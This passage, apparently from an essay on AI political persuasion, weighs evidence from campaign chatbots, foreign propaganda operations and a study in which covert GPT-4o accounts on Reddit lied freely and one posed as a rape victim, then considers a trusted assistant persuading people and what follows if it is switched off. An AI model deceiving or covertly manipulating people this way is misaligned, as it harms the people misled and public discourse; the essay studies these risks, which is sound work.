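Some campaigns did use AI to converse with people by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic candidate in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts and about 400 people, or 1.7 percent, had an exchange with the chatbot. Even if one in twenty of those people had changed their vote, he would have gained only 20 votes. A consulting firm, Vector Political, got over 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts, or about 1.2 percent. One of its partners says that 10 to 20 percent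 of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. If so, the chatbots are fairly good at keeping people talking, but very few people start a conversation with them.

Simon makes the same point in general terms, saying that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign but too small to detect in an election result.

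Foreign propagandists also struggle to find an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on foreign propaganda scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore quoted by CNA, warns that other operations may have gone unnoticed.

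In one case of successful AI persuasion outside a laboratory, researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum whose members ask others to change their minds. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts the accounts' success at the 98th percentile of users. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. They also didn't have to compete for attention on this forum. Linch still gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world, and guesses that current AI persuades better than an average person but less well than an average professional.

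The doubters' argument is weaker in this scenario because an assistant already has people's attention. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is easy in experiments because participants volunteer their attention, read long answers and trust the AI by default. Many people who use ChatGPT every day do the same without being paid. People also spend hours with an assistant because it is useful, and Barnes thought other persuaders lack that time. Tadepalli's claim is narrower than his title suggests, since he sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform and could manipulate its recommendations.

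The doubters can reply that Kalla's covert chatbot also had its users' attention and still achieved very little, and that most people don't care much about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that even with widespread use of AI, people will still see little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Sacha Altay similarly found that AI mattered much less in the elections of 2023 and 2024 than politicians' willingness to lie and break norms.

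People who worry about AI persuasion can answer Kalla's result by pointing to proactive agents, but that answer has not yet been tested. No experiment has let an assistant choose, over several months, when to raise a political subject. For now, the doubters have better evidence about campaigns, and neither side has much evidence about a trusted assistant that can start conversations itself.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* does name one danger close to this scenario, which is that states that control AI development will build their preferred narratives into the AI. Such a state could also ban foreign assistants and punish newspapers, removing the rival voices that an AI faces in a competitive market.

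### After the AI is silenced

If people managed to switch the AI off, those it had persuaded would hear its critics again. Many of the beliefs it had instilled would probably fade, so dissent might return without anyone having to rebuild it. By contrast, a ruler who takes power by force can kill the opposition's leaders and wreck its printing presses, and removing him restores neither. But persuasion is easier to undo than force only while people keep the means to disagree. If everyone had asked the assistant for the news for ten years and newspapers had closed in that time, a reader who began to have doubts would find few reporters left to turn to.
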